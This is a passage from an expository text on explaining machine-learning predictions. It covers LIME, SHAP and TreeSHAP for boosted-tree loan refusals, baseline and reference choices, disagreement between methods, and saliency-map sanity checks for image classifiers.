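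Koike objects that the number of terms is only part of the problem, because learned curves and heat maps can be too jagged to check against what experts know. His model allows only 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Its error on Bikeshare is 66.0, about a third higher than the 49.4 of the explainable boosting machine, which uses 13 curves and up to 65 pairs of features. Koike didn't test whether people understand his shorter, smoother explanation better.

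## Loan decisions made by boosted trees

An additive model gives each feature its own curve. Gradient-boosted trees do not have this restriction and often predict better as a result, and some lenders now use such complex models instead of scorecards. These lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, but they cannot read the reasons from a scorecard's points. They have to compute each feature's contribution from the trained model, and the result depends on choices that neither mathematics nor the regulation determines.

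### Hundreds of trees and no list of points

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Suppose the first question in a lender's tree is whether the applicant's card use is above 60%. If it isn't, the tree lowers the log-odds of default by 0.10. If it is, the next question is whether the applicant paid late in the past year, and the tree adds 0.40 for yes and 0.05 for no. Late payment matters only when card use is high, so the two inputs interact.

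Like the explainable boosting machine, gradient boosting builds a model from many trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. But a tree in an ordinary boosted model can combine any of the features, so the trees don't merge into one curve for each feature. *XGBoost* (2016) describes a popular program for fitting such models and reports that every top-ten team in a 2015 data-mining contest used it.

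Suppose a lender fits 500 trees with up to four questions on each path. Each tree gives an applicant one number, and the score is a starting value plus those 500 numbers. The lender could print an exact and complete list of them, but the list wouldn't show how much each feature contributes, because each number depends on a combination of up to four answers. Card use, for example, might appear in hundreds of those combinations.

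### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction of any model by imitating the model near that case. It has four steps:

1. Create thousands of variants of the applicant by switching off random sets of features.
2. Run the model on every variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant.
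4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a handful of features.

The coefficients of the small fitted model are the explanation. With 5,000 variants, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may imitate the model badly even close to the applicant if the model is highly nonlinear there. They suggest measuring how well the sum matches the model's outputs on the variants and showing users the result.

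The AND function shows how much LIME's coefficients depend on what counts as close. In this example, both inputs of x₁ AND x₂ are 1, and all four combinations occur equally often among the variants. LIME's weights fall exponentially with squared distance, so if a variant with one input off has weight t, the variant with both off has weight t². The best-fitting weighted sum then gives each input a coefficient of 1 / (1 + t). This is nearly 1, the input's removal difference, when t is close to 0, and ½, its Shapley value, when t is 1. At t = ½, each coefficient is ⅔, and the two add up to 1⅓ although the output is 1. The AND function doesn't determine t, so somebody has to choose it.

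LIME also draws its variants at random, so two explanations of the same decision can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook such sources of uncertainty.

### Kernel SHAP and the cost of exact values

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values. A variant with k of n features switched on gets the weight

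(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a variant with only one feature on, or only one off, counts 70 times as much as a variant with five on. For the variants with everything on or everything off, the formula gives infinity. This forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly in those two cases, which guarantees completeness. For AND, each input gets ½.

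They named the method Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it works for any model because it only needs to run the model and record its output. But to get exact values, it has to run all 2ⁿ variants, so each extra feature doubles the number of runs. Thirty features make about a billion variants. If the lender fills in the missing values from 100 past applicants in turn, explaining one refusal takes 107 billion runs. Sarpong and Commey put the general limit for exact values at about 20 features. Above that, Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the variants.

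### TreeSHAP

Trees allow a shortcut in computing Shapley values. By the additivity axiom, a feature's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for the individual trees. Within one tree, a path of ten questions involves at most ten features, however many the lender collects. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which goes through each tree and tracks what proportion of all feature sets of each size would lead to each leaf, the end of a path.

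Tree SHAP cuts the computing time for feature contributions from proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ to proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, n the number of features and D the greatest depth. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the last factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction by a model of that size with 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds.

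They also showed what was wrong with an earlier and simpler method, which follows a case down the tree and credits each question with the change it makes to the average prediction. Their example has two trees for disease risk. Tree A gives 80 to patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Tree B does the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risks are 20 and 25. For a patient with both symptoms, the methods divide the difference from the average like this:

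| | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, following the path | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Tree B, following the path | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Tree A, Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Tree B, Shapley value | 30 | 35 | 65 |

A cough matters more in tree B than in tree A, but the older method lowers its credit from 40 to 25 only because the cough question comes first in tree B instead of second. Lundberg and colleagues also showed tree A to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split.

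TreeSHAP can also separate out interactions. For tree A, it gives 20 to fever, 20 to the cough and 20 to their combination, which is more informative than giving 30 to each symptom. But the list of interactions can be long, since 30 features make 435 pairs. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) provides a faster algorithm for interactions among any number of features, but a longer list is no easier to fit in a letter.

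### What it means for a feature to be absent

All these methods need a replacement for a feature that is switched off. A common solution is to average the model's output over past applicants. One way to do this is to keep the applicant's known features and take the rest from random past applicants, whether or not the combination is realistic. Another is to use only past applicants who match the current applicant on the known features, which statisticians call conditioning.

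The choice matters when features are related. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the model f = x₁, which ignores a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both features are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. When both are 1, the model's output is 1, and its average output over all cases is ½.

| Known features | Average output, independent replacement | Average output, conditioning |
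|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of x₁** | ½ | ¼ |
| **Contribution of x₂** | 0 | ¼ |

The two methods differ in a single row. If x₂ is 1, x₁ is also 1, so conditioning on x₂ raises the average output to 1 and x₂ receives half the credit.

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement because they think an explanation should describe what the computer does with its inputs, whatever relations exist between the features in the world. Changing x₂ inside the computer while leaving x₁ alone doesn't change the output, so x₂ contributed nothing. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, then assumed independence to make the values easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to discourage others from trying to improve the approximation.

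This argument is strong for refusal letters, because a lender may cite only factors that its system scored, and conditioning can give credit to a factor that the system didn't score. Suppose a model uses postcode in a city where postcode is closely related to ethnicity. If ethnicity is among the features the lender explains, it could appear under conditioning as a main reason for refusal even though the model never received it.

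But that is also the argument for conditioning. Someone checking the model for discrimination wants to know whether its scores track ethnicity, and a contribution of zero would falsely reassure them. Independent replacement also has a more general problem. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every existing applicant, yet it gives all the credit to x₁ in one and to x₂ in the other. Chance in training may determine which of two near-duplicate inputs a boosted model uses.

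*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes from two examples with real data that neither approach is right in general. Independent replacement suits questions about the model, while conditioning suits questions about the data. *Causal Shapley Values* offers a third approach, based on the effects of changing a feature in the world. It would give x₂ half the credit if x₂ causes x₁, and none if x₁ causes x₂. This approach requires someone to supply the causal knowledge.

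The theorem that makes the Shapley value unique applies only after someone has decided what the model's output is for each set of known features, so it doesn't settle that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find that different choices give such different results that the uniqueness claim loses its meaning. They recommend replacing each absent feature's value with its value in one reference case, a method they call Baseline Shapley.

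Knowing that a lender used TreeSHAP doesn't tell a reader which version it used. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP has one mode that replaces features independently and another that estimates conditional averages from the tree itself. When a split tests an absent feature, the second mode follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each. This is not full conditioning, because if a tree splits only on x₁, knowing x₂ doesn't change the path, so x₂ gets zero, as it does in the first mode.

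### Applicants who could not exist

Replacing features independently creates cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Many features in credit records have fixed relations. Card use, for example, is the balance divided by the limit. A method that replaces only the balance might run the model on someone with a limit of 1,000 euros, a balance of 900 euros and card use of 10%. The model's training data contained no such person, so its output for them means little.

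In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) replace limit, balance and card use together as a block, to avoid odd combinations of the three. Odd combinations of different blocks remain possible. To see how much these matter, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records with known true risk. The model's typical error in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.23 for ordinary applicants, 0.23 to 0.30 for refused ones and 0.24 to 0.27 for artificial mixtures of a refused and a passing applicant. The model was therefore no less accurate on the mixtures than on the refused applicants. Real records could have stricter relations between blocks than the simulated ones.

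Blocks also make the explanation coarser. An applicant who learns that the card block counted against them still doesn't know whether the balance is too high or the limit too low. A lender also generally can't get a block's Shapley value by adding up the values TreeSHAP gives for its three features, so it has to calculate the value for the block as a whole.

### Which values a computer can find exactly

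Conditioning avoids impossible applicants but makes Shapley values much harder to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the difficulty of the problem for several kinds of model. A case is tractable if the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Other cases are NP-hard, meaning that a method that met this limit could also be used to solve a huge range of problems for which no fast method is known.

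When a lender fills in missing values from a table of past cases, exact Shapley values are tractable for linear models, single trees and the numerical scores of tree ensembles if the lender uses independent replacement or a single reference. Conditioning makes the problem NP-hard even for a single tree, which is why TreeSHAP's second mode only approximates conditioning.

Computing exact values is NP-hard, even with a single reference, if the output is a yes-or-no decision by the whole ensemble. It is also intractable with a single reference for the neural networks that Marzouk and colleagues studied. An algorithm in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) goes through every way of choosing one path from each tree. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, that would be more than 10¹²⁰ combinations.

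These results describe the worst cases, and an estimate may be good enough in practice. Still, they mean that a lender using boosted trees can quickly compute each input's exact contribution to the score, but not to the refusal. The standard methods explain the score on a scorecard too. The Shapley values for the decision were easy to compute there only because the invented card has three characteristics.

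### From contributions to reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for generating reasons for loan refusals, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the procedure in detail. It first groups related features into factors that a refusal letter can name. It then uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile among those factors, and reports the largest contributions.

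The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate this with a reference set at a favourable level, the 75th percentile, on every feature. The procedure also allows a reference close to the approval line, which Shanklin and colleagues argue for, for much the same reason that favours the just-passing average on a scorecard.

The choice of reference applicants matters a great deal, even among those near the approval line. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated five populations and took 400 refused applicants from each. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had barely passed, chosen either at random or for similarity, measured by how often they reached the same leaves as the refused applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%.

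One applicant had used 53% of their card limit and had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account. A positive number in the table means that the input raised the estimated risk.

| | Against random passing applicants | Against similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use of the references | 53% | 27% |
| References with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
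| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history length | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other contributions | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

All the similar references had also paid late, so late payment no longer set this applicant apart and card borrowing became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. If a letter gave two reasons based on the random references, one would be length of credit history, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. In the formula behind the simulation, people with heavy card use are less risky if their credit history is short. The contribution is accurate for that formula, but an applicant who read it as "your history is too short" would be badly misled.

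Interactions between inputs make it hard to say how much each one contributes, even when everyone agrees on a reference. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
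| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though fixing either of the other two factors would help more. If the card use figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much the result changes when each one is removed would solve this case. But when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with OR, that ranking would leave both out of the letter.

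The same difficulty affects tests of explanations. One common test measures how far the score falls when the factors named in an explanation are removed. Another measures how much of the score remains when only those factors are kept. Suppose a penalty of 4 requires both A and B, a penalty of 3 requires either C or D, and the applicant has all four. If the letter has room for one reason, A does better on the removal test, since removing A takes away 4 and removing C takes away nothing. C does better on the keeping test, since C alone preserves 3 and A alone preserves nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove that several published tests of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders in this way.

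In 2023, FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested tools that produce reasons for loan refusals, and judged those reasons by different criteria from those used in other tests. A vendor's claim that its tool is faithful therefore means little unless the vendor also says which test the tool passed.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

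The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS has seven for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank.

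Boosted trees were among the models tested, but these figures don't measure how unreliable tree explanations are. The other four methods use gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. A tree's output changes in steps, so it has no useful slope and those methods don't suit it.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different things. In the rent formula, ranking features by slope puts distance first, while ranking them by Shapley value for the 70 m² flat puts area first, and both rankings are correct.

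Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes keeping explanation methods as they are and training models so that the methods agree about them more often. Developers control the amount of agreement. This could leave a lender with fewer conflicting explanations of a loan decision, but two methods can agree and still miss the same interaction between inputs.

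### Explanations that hide something

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest lender can build a model that relies on a sensitive feature, such as race, while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless features. An inspector who sees only the explanations can't rule this out. They would need access to the model itself, or to its decisions for different groups of applicants.

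This undermines refusal letters as a deterrent to discrimination. A lender could also mislead applicants without rigging the model, by computing contributions with several legitimate references and sending each applicant the list of reasons that is hardest to dispute. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, two defensible references gave different main reasons in about a third of cases.

### Fixing the choices in advance

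Lenders could address this by choosing the method and the reference before they see any applications, and by recording both. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report contributions. Shanklin and colleagues want the choices published with a justification, so that others can challenge them.

The record has to state whether the software averages log-odds or probabilities. Suppose two past applicants who match on the known features have log-odds of 0 and 4. The average of their log-odds is 2, but the average of their probabilities, 50% and 98%, is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, the same past applicants and the same definition of absence and still report different contributions.

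Choosing in advance stops a lender from picking a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still adopt a poor reference for everybody, so the justification for its choices matters as much as the record of them. A lender could also return to a model that is additive by design. That would end the argument over how to divide interactions but not the one over the reference, as the scorecard's two averages show.

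Sudjianto and Burakov suggest separating the question about the data from the question about the score. Their measure, conditional weight of evidence, is the change in the log-odds of default when an analyst who already knows the rest of the record learns one more block. If learning someone's card borrowing raises their estimated chance of default from 10% to 20%, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25 and the evidence is log 2.25, or 0.81. For the applicant in the table above, the true values are 1.05 for card borrowing and 2.01 for late payments, and they don't depend on which passing applicants are chosen.

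Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the measure can't replace contributions in a refusal letter, because it doesn't explain why the applicant's score differs from the scores of those who passed. The values for individual inputs also need not add up to the total. If a record lists the same late payment twice, each entry adds no evidence once the other is known, however strongly the late payment predicts default.

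## An image classifier and maps of important pixels

A lender that explains a refusal can at least name its inputs, but an image classifier's inputs are the brightness values of pixels. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), for a total of 150,528 numbers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories, turns those numbers into a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score.

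No input has a fixed meaning by itself. The red value in row 100, column 80 may belong to a husky's ear in one photo and to snow in the next. Researchers therefore display the list of contributions as a picture, called a heat map or saliency map, in which brighter spots mark more important pixels. The reader then groups the bright spots into an ear or a patch of snow, which the list itself doesn't identify.

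Heat maps can mislead people in three ways. The method may produce much the same map whatever the network has learned. The map may correctly show where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. Or people may assume that the network uses the bright area as they would.

### Slopes and saturation

The simplest heat maps show the gradient, or slope, for each input. The slope for a pixel's red value, for example, is the rate at which the "husky" score would change if that value rose very slightly. A computer finds all 150,528 slopes by working backwards once through the network's layers. To draw the map, people usually combine each pixel's three slopes into one number and ignore its sign.

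In the rent formula, the slopes are the weights, and they are the same for every flat. In a network they differ from photo to photo, and they can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, x must have caused the whole rise in output, because it is the only input. But the slope at 2 is 0, so a gradient map assigns x a contribution of 0.

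Saturation, where further changes to an input hardly affect the output, also happens in large networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) brightened photos in steps from black to normal and ran Inception V4 on each version. Inception V4 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect patterns wherever they occur. The score for the correct category rose early and then levelled off, so small changes to a photo at full brightness hardly affected it.

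### Adding up the slopes along the way

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by measuring slopes all the way from the baseline to the actual input. For input i, with actual value xᵢ and baseline value x′ᵢ, the contribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's score, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual input). The integral is the average slope between the baseline and the input.

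In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, so the input at each point is 2α. The slope is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so it averages ½. The contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full increase in the output. If the baseline is 1 instead, the slope is 0 along the whole path and x contributes nothing. This is also correct, because the output is already 1 at the baseline.

For a real network, the computer averages the slopes at a limited number of points. With five points in the example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the contribution comes out as 0.8. Completeness exposes the error, since the total should be 1, and more points reduce it. Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough. For comparison, adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image in just one order, as a first step towards Shapley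 values, takes 10,000 runs of the network. (A theorem about what such scores can reveal covers both integrated gradients and SHAP; see "What has been proved about contribution scores".)

Drawing the map loses some of this precision. If one pixel contributes +0.5 and another −0.5, a map without signs shows two equally bright spots. Each map is also rescaled to its own brightest point, so a map whose contributions add up to 10 can look the same as one whose contributions add up to 0.1.

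When the score saturates early in the integrated gradients path, levelling off while the photo is still almost black, nearly all the credit comes from that part of the path. The map then mostly describes how the network responds to very dark versions of the photo.

### A baseline for a photo

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that the network scores near zero, and for object recognition they suggest a black one. But the formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. That difference is 0 when both are black, so a black pixel gets no credit however much the network depends on it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a photo of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale.

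Suppose a toy classifier detects dark spots on skin by subtracting the brightness of the spot from the brightness of the surrounding skin, where black is 0 and white is 1. For a photo with skin at 0.8 and a black spot at 0, the score is 0.8.

| Baseline | Its score | Contribution of the skin | Contribution of the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| White | 0 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

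Every row adds up to 0.8, and every baseline scores zero, as recommended. The rows disagree only because their baselines differ, as with the scorecard. A doctor who saw only the first row would conclude that the spot didn't matter.

This problem arises with real photos in skin cancer research. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and with that baseline the method would give a dark lesion no importance.

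Other baselines have their own faults. A white baseline gives no credit to white pixels. A blurred copy of the photo gives little credit to smooth areas, because blurring barely changes them. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images fixes that, but somebody still has to choose the kind of noise. Setting each pixel to the extreme value furthest from its actual one produces something close to a negative of the photo, which keeps much of the information the baseline is supposed to lack.

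*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that all these baselines have to be valid inputs, so the network can't distinguish a missing pixel from one that really is black. Unlike a person looking at a partly covered photo, the network can't simply ignore the missing part. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) treats this as a general problem for methods that remove parts of images.

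For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues against black, blurred and noisy baselines because they don't look like real scans. Another patient's scan is realistic, but its anatomy doesn't line up, so the blends along the path are implausible. The paper argues for a counterfactual baseline, which is the patient's own scan, altered so that the condition is absent. This is close to what a doctor would mean by absence, but the map then also depends on the program that alters the scan.

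### Maps that barely change when the network does

Early researchers often judged heat maps by eye, and a map that traced the outline of a bird looked like a good explanation of the answer "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They used the convolutional network Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Besides gradient maps and integrated gradients, they tested these methods:

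- Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the photo.
- Guided Backprop calculates slopes but sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures.
- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose units form a coarse grid over the photo. It weights each pattern detected there by the average slope of the score with respect to that pattern, adds up the results for each cell and keeps the positive ones.
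- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

The first test replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, in 17 steps for Inception v3. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same after this change can't be showing what the trained network learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

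In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat, but for the digit 0 they still marked most of the digit as positively important, which could easily pass for a sensible explanation.

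With random weights, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of the bird, but positive and negative contributions were scrambled. Both methods multiply the slopes by the pixel values (or their distance from the baseline), so part of the photo appears in the map whatever the slopes are.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters. In that network, a pixel's slope depends only on which nearby units are switched on. The same units are on throughout a uniform area, so all the slopes there are equal. The pattern of active units is different at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filters' weights are random.

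### Objections to the randomisation tests

The first objection, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), came before the October paper and answered an earlier workshop version by the same group, which had ignored the signs of contributions. Sundararajan and Taly examined integrated gradients on MNIST, where about 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, the method gives those pixels exactly zero for any network, trained or random. These shared zeros were enough to push the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps close to 1, the value for identical rankings. The correlation fell to about 0.4 without the black pixels, and to 0 with signs included. They added that they had not shown such maps to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown them to be untrustworthy. The October paper reported correlations both with and without signs.

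Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had determined the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so correct maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They made a new task by joining two small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test.

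Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of random noise gets an excellent score on the test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the lake stays irrelevant however the upper layers change. They found a similar problem in a network with connections that skip layers. After they randomised a single layer, its scores for the 1,000 categories stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should hardly have changed.

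They then covered the most important regions of each photo with blurred patches and measured how far the score fell. Guided Backprop identified those regions better than plain gradients or integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomisation test. They conclude that this test can show whether a map responds to the network's weights but can't rank the methods that pass.

Guided Backprop's maps can therefore depend on the network, although the 2018 results suggested that they don't. But most people use heat maps on ordinary photos. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map for a photo, that map doesn't show what the trained network learned, even if it is correct for both.

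### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. The original design cuts a photo into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Many later designs restrict or simplify this exchange.

The best methods for one kind of network are often not the best for another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 photos. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest point of the map fell within a rectangle around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

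The rectangle is an easy target because it covers most of many photos. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of a map's total brightness fell on the object's exact outline. For Grad-CAM, the two measures give:

| Network | Brightest point in the rectangle | Brightness on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (original transformer design) | 93% | 56% |
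| Swin-B (exchange within windows) | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (simplified exchange) | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin-B by the first measure, but about half of its map lies off the object by the second. No method exceeds 60% on the second measure for any of the networks. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's brightest point falls inside the rectangle less often than a randomly chosen point does. The networks differ in size as well as design, so design may not explain all of the difference in their scores.

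Two of the 13 methods were made for transformers, but they apply to only one of the seven networks, because the others exchange information between patches differently. One of the two, attention rollout, gave very stable maps that located the object poorly, so a stable map isn't necessarily informative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead builds a transformer that produces its own maps, which did change when its weights were randomised.

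A method's name may not be enough to tell readers what someone computed. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published work, found that papers often don't specify which layer they used, how they treated the patches or in what order they averaged. Some papers use the map to choose which part of an image to process next, so these unstated choices can affect a system's output as well as its explanation.

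Location scores also assume that a network should rely on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photo of a cabbage butterfly where integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf it sat on. If the leaf contributed to the network's classification, a map that left it out would get a higher location score despite being less faithful to the network.

### Knowing where but not what

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people on whether heat maps help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied photos with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for new photos shown without maps. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the photo, which had nothing to do with the network.

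There were three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used ImageNet photos, half of which the network had got wrong. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last of three sessions:

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
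|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where knowing which part of the photo the network uses is nearly enough to explain its answer. Once people notice that the highlighted area is always the background, they can guess the rule. On the ImageNet photos, no method did better than showing no map across all three sessions. If a map highlights an animal's head, the network might be relying on the shape of the ears, the colour of the eyes or the texture of the fur, and each would lead to different predictions for the next photo. An entry such as "late payments" in a list of reasons for refusing a loan doesn't have this ambiguity.

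More faithful maps wouldn't necessarily be more useful. Colin and colleagues found that none of the standard measures of faithfulness predicted when maps would be useful. A better predictor was how hard people found it to say what in the highlighted area mattered.

A smaller study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found a modest benefit. Its 64 participants predicted a classifier's answers correctly 60.7% of the time with heat maps and 55.1% without, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

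### Reasons supplied by the reader

Even an edge detector can mark the parts of a photo that seem relevant to the right answer. Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 that people may take such a picture as confirmation that the network uses sensible evidence. The risk is greatest when a network relies on something its users haven't thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues. For example, they added a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the cue to other images moved at least 85% of them into the associated category, confirming that the networks used it.

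They then showed 200 people a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some were warned that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. The median answers for classifiers that did rely on one were:

| Shown to participants | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
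| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

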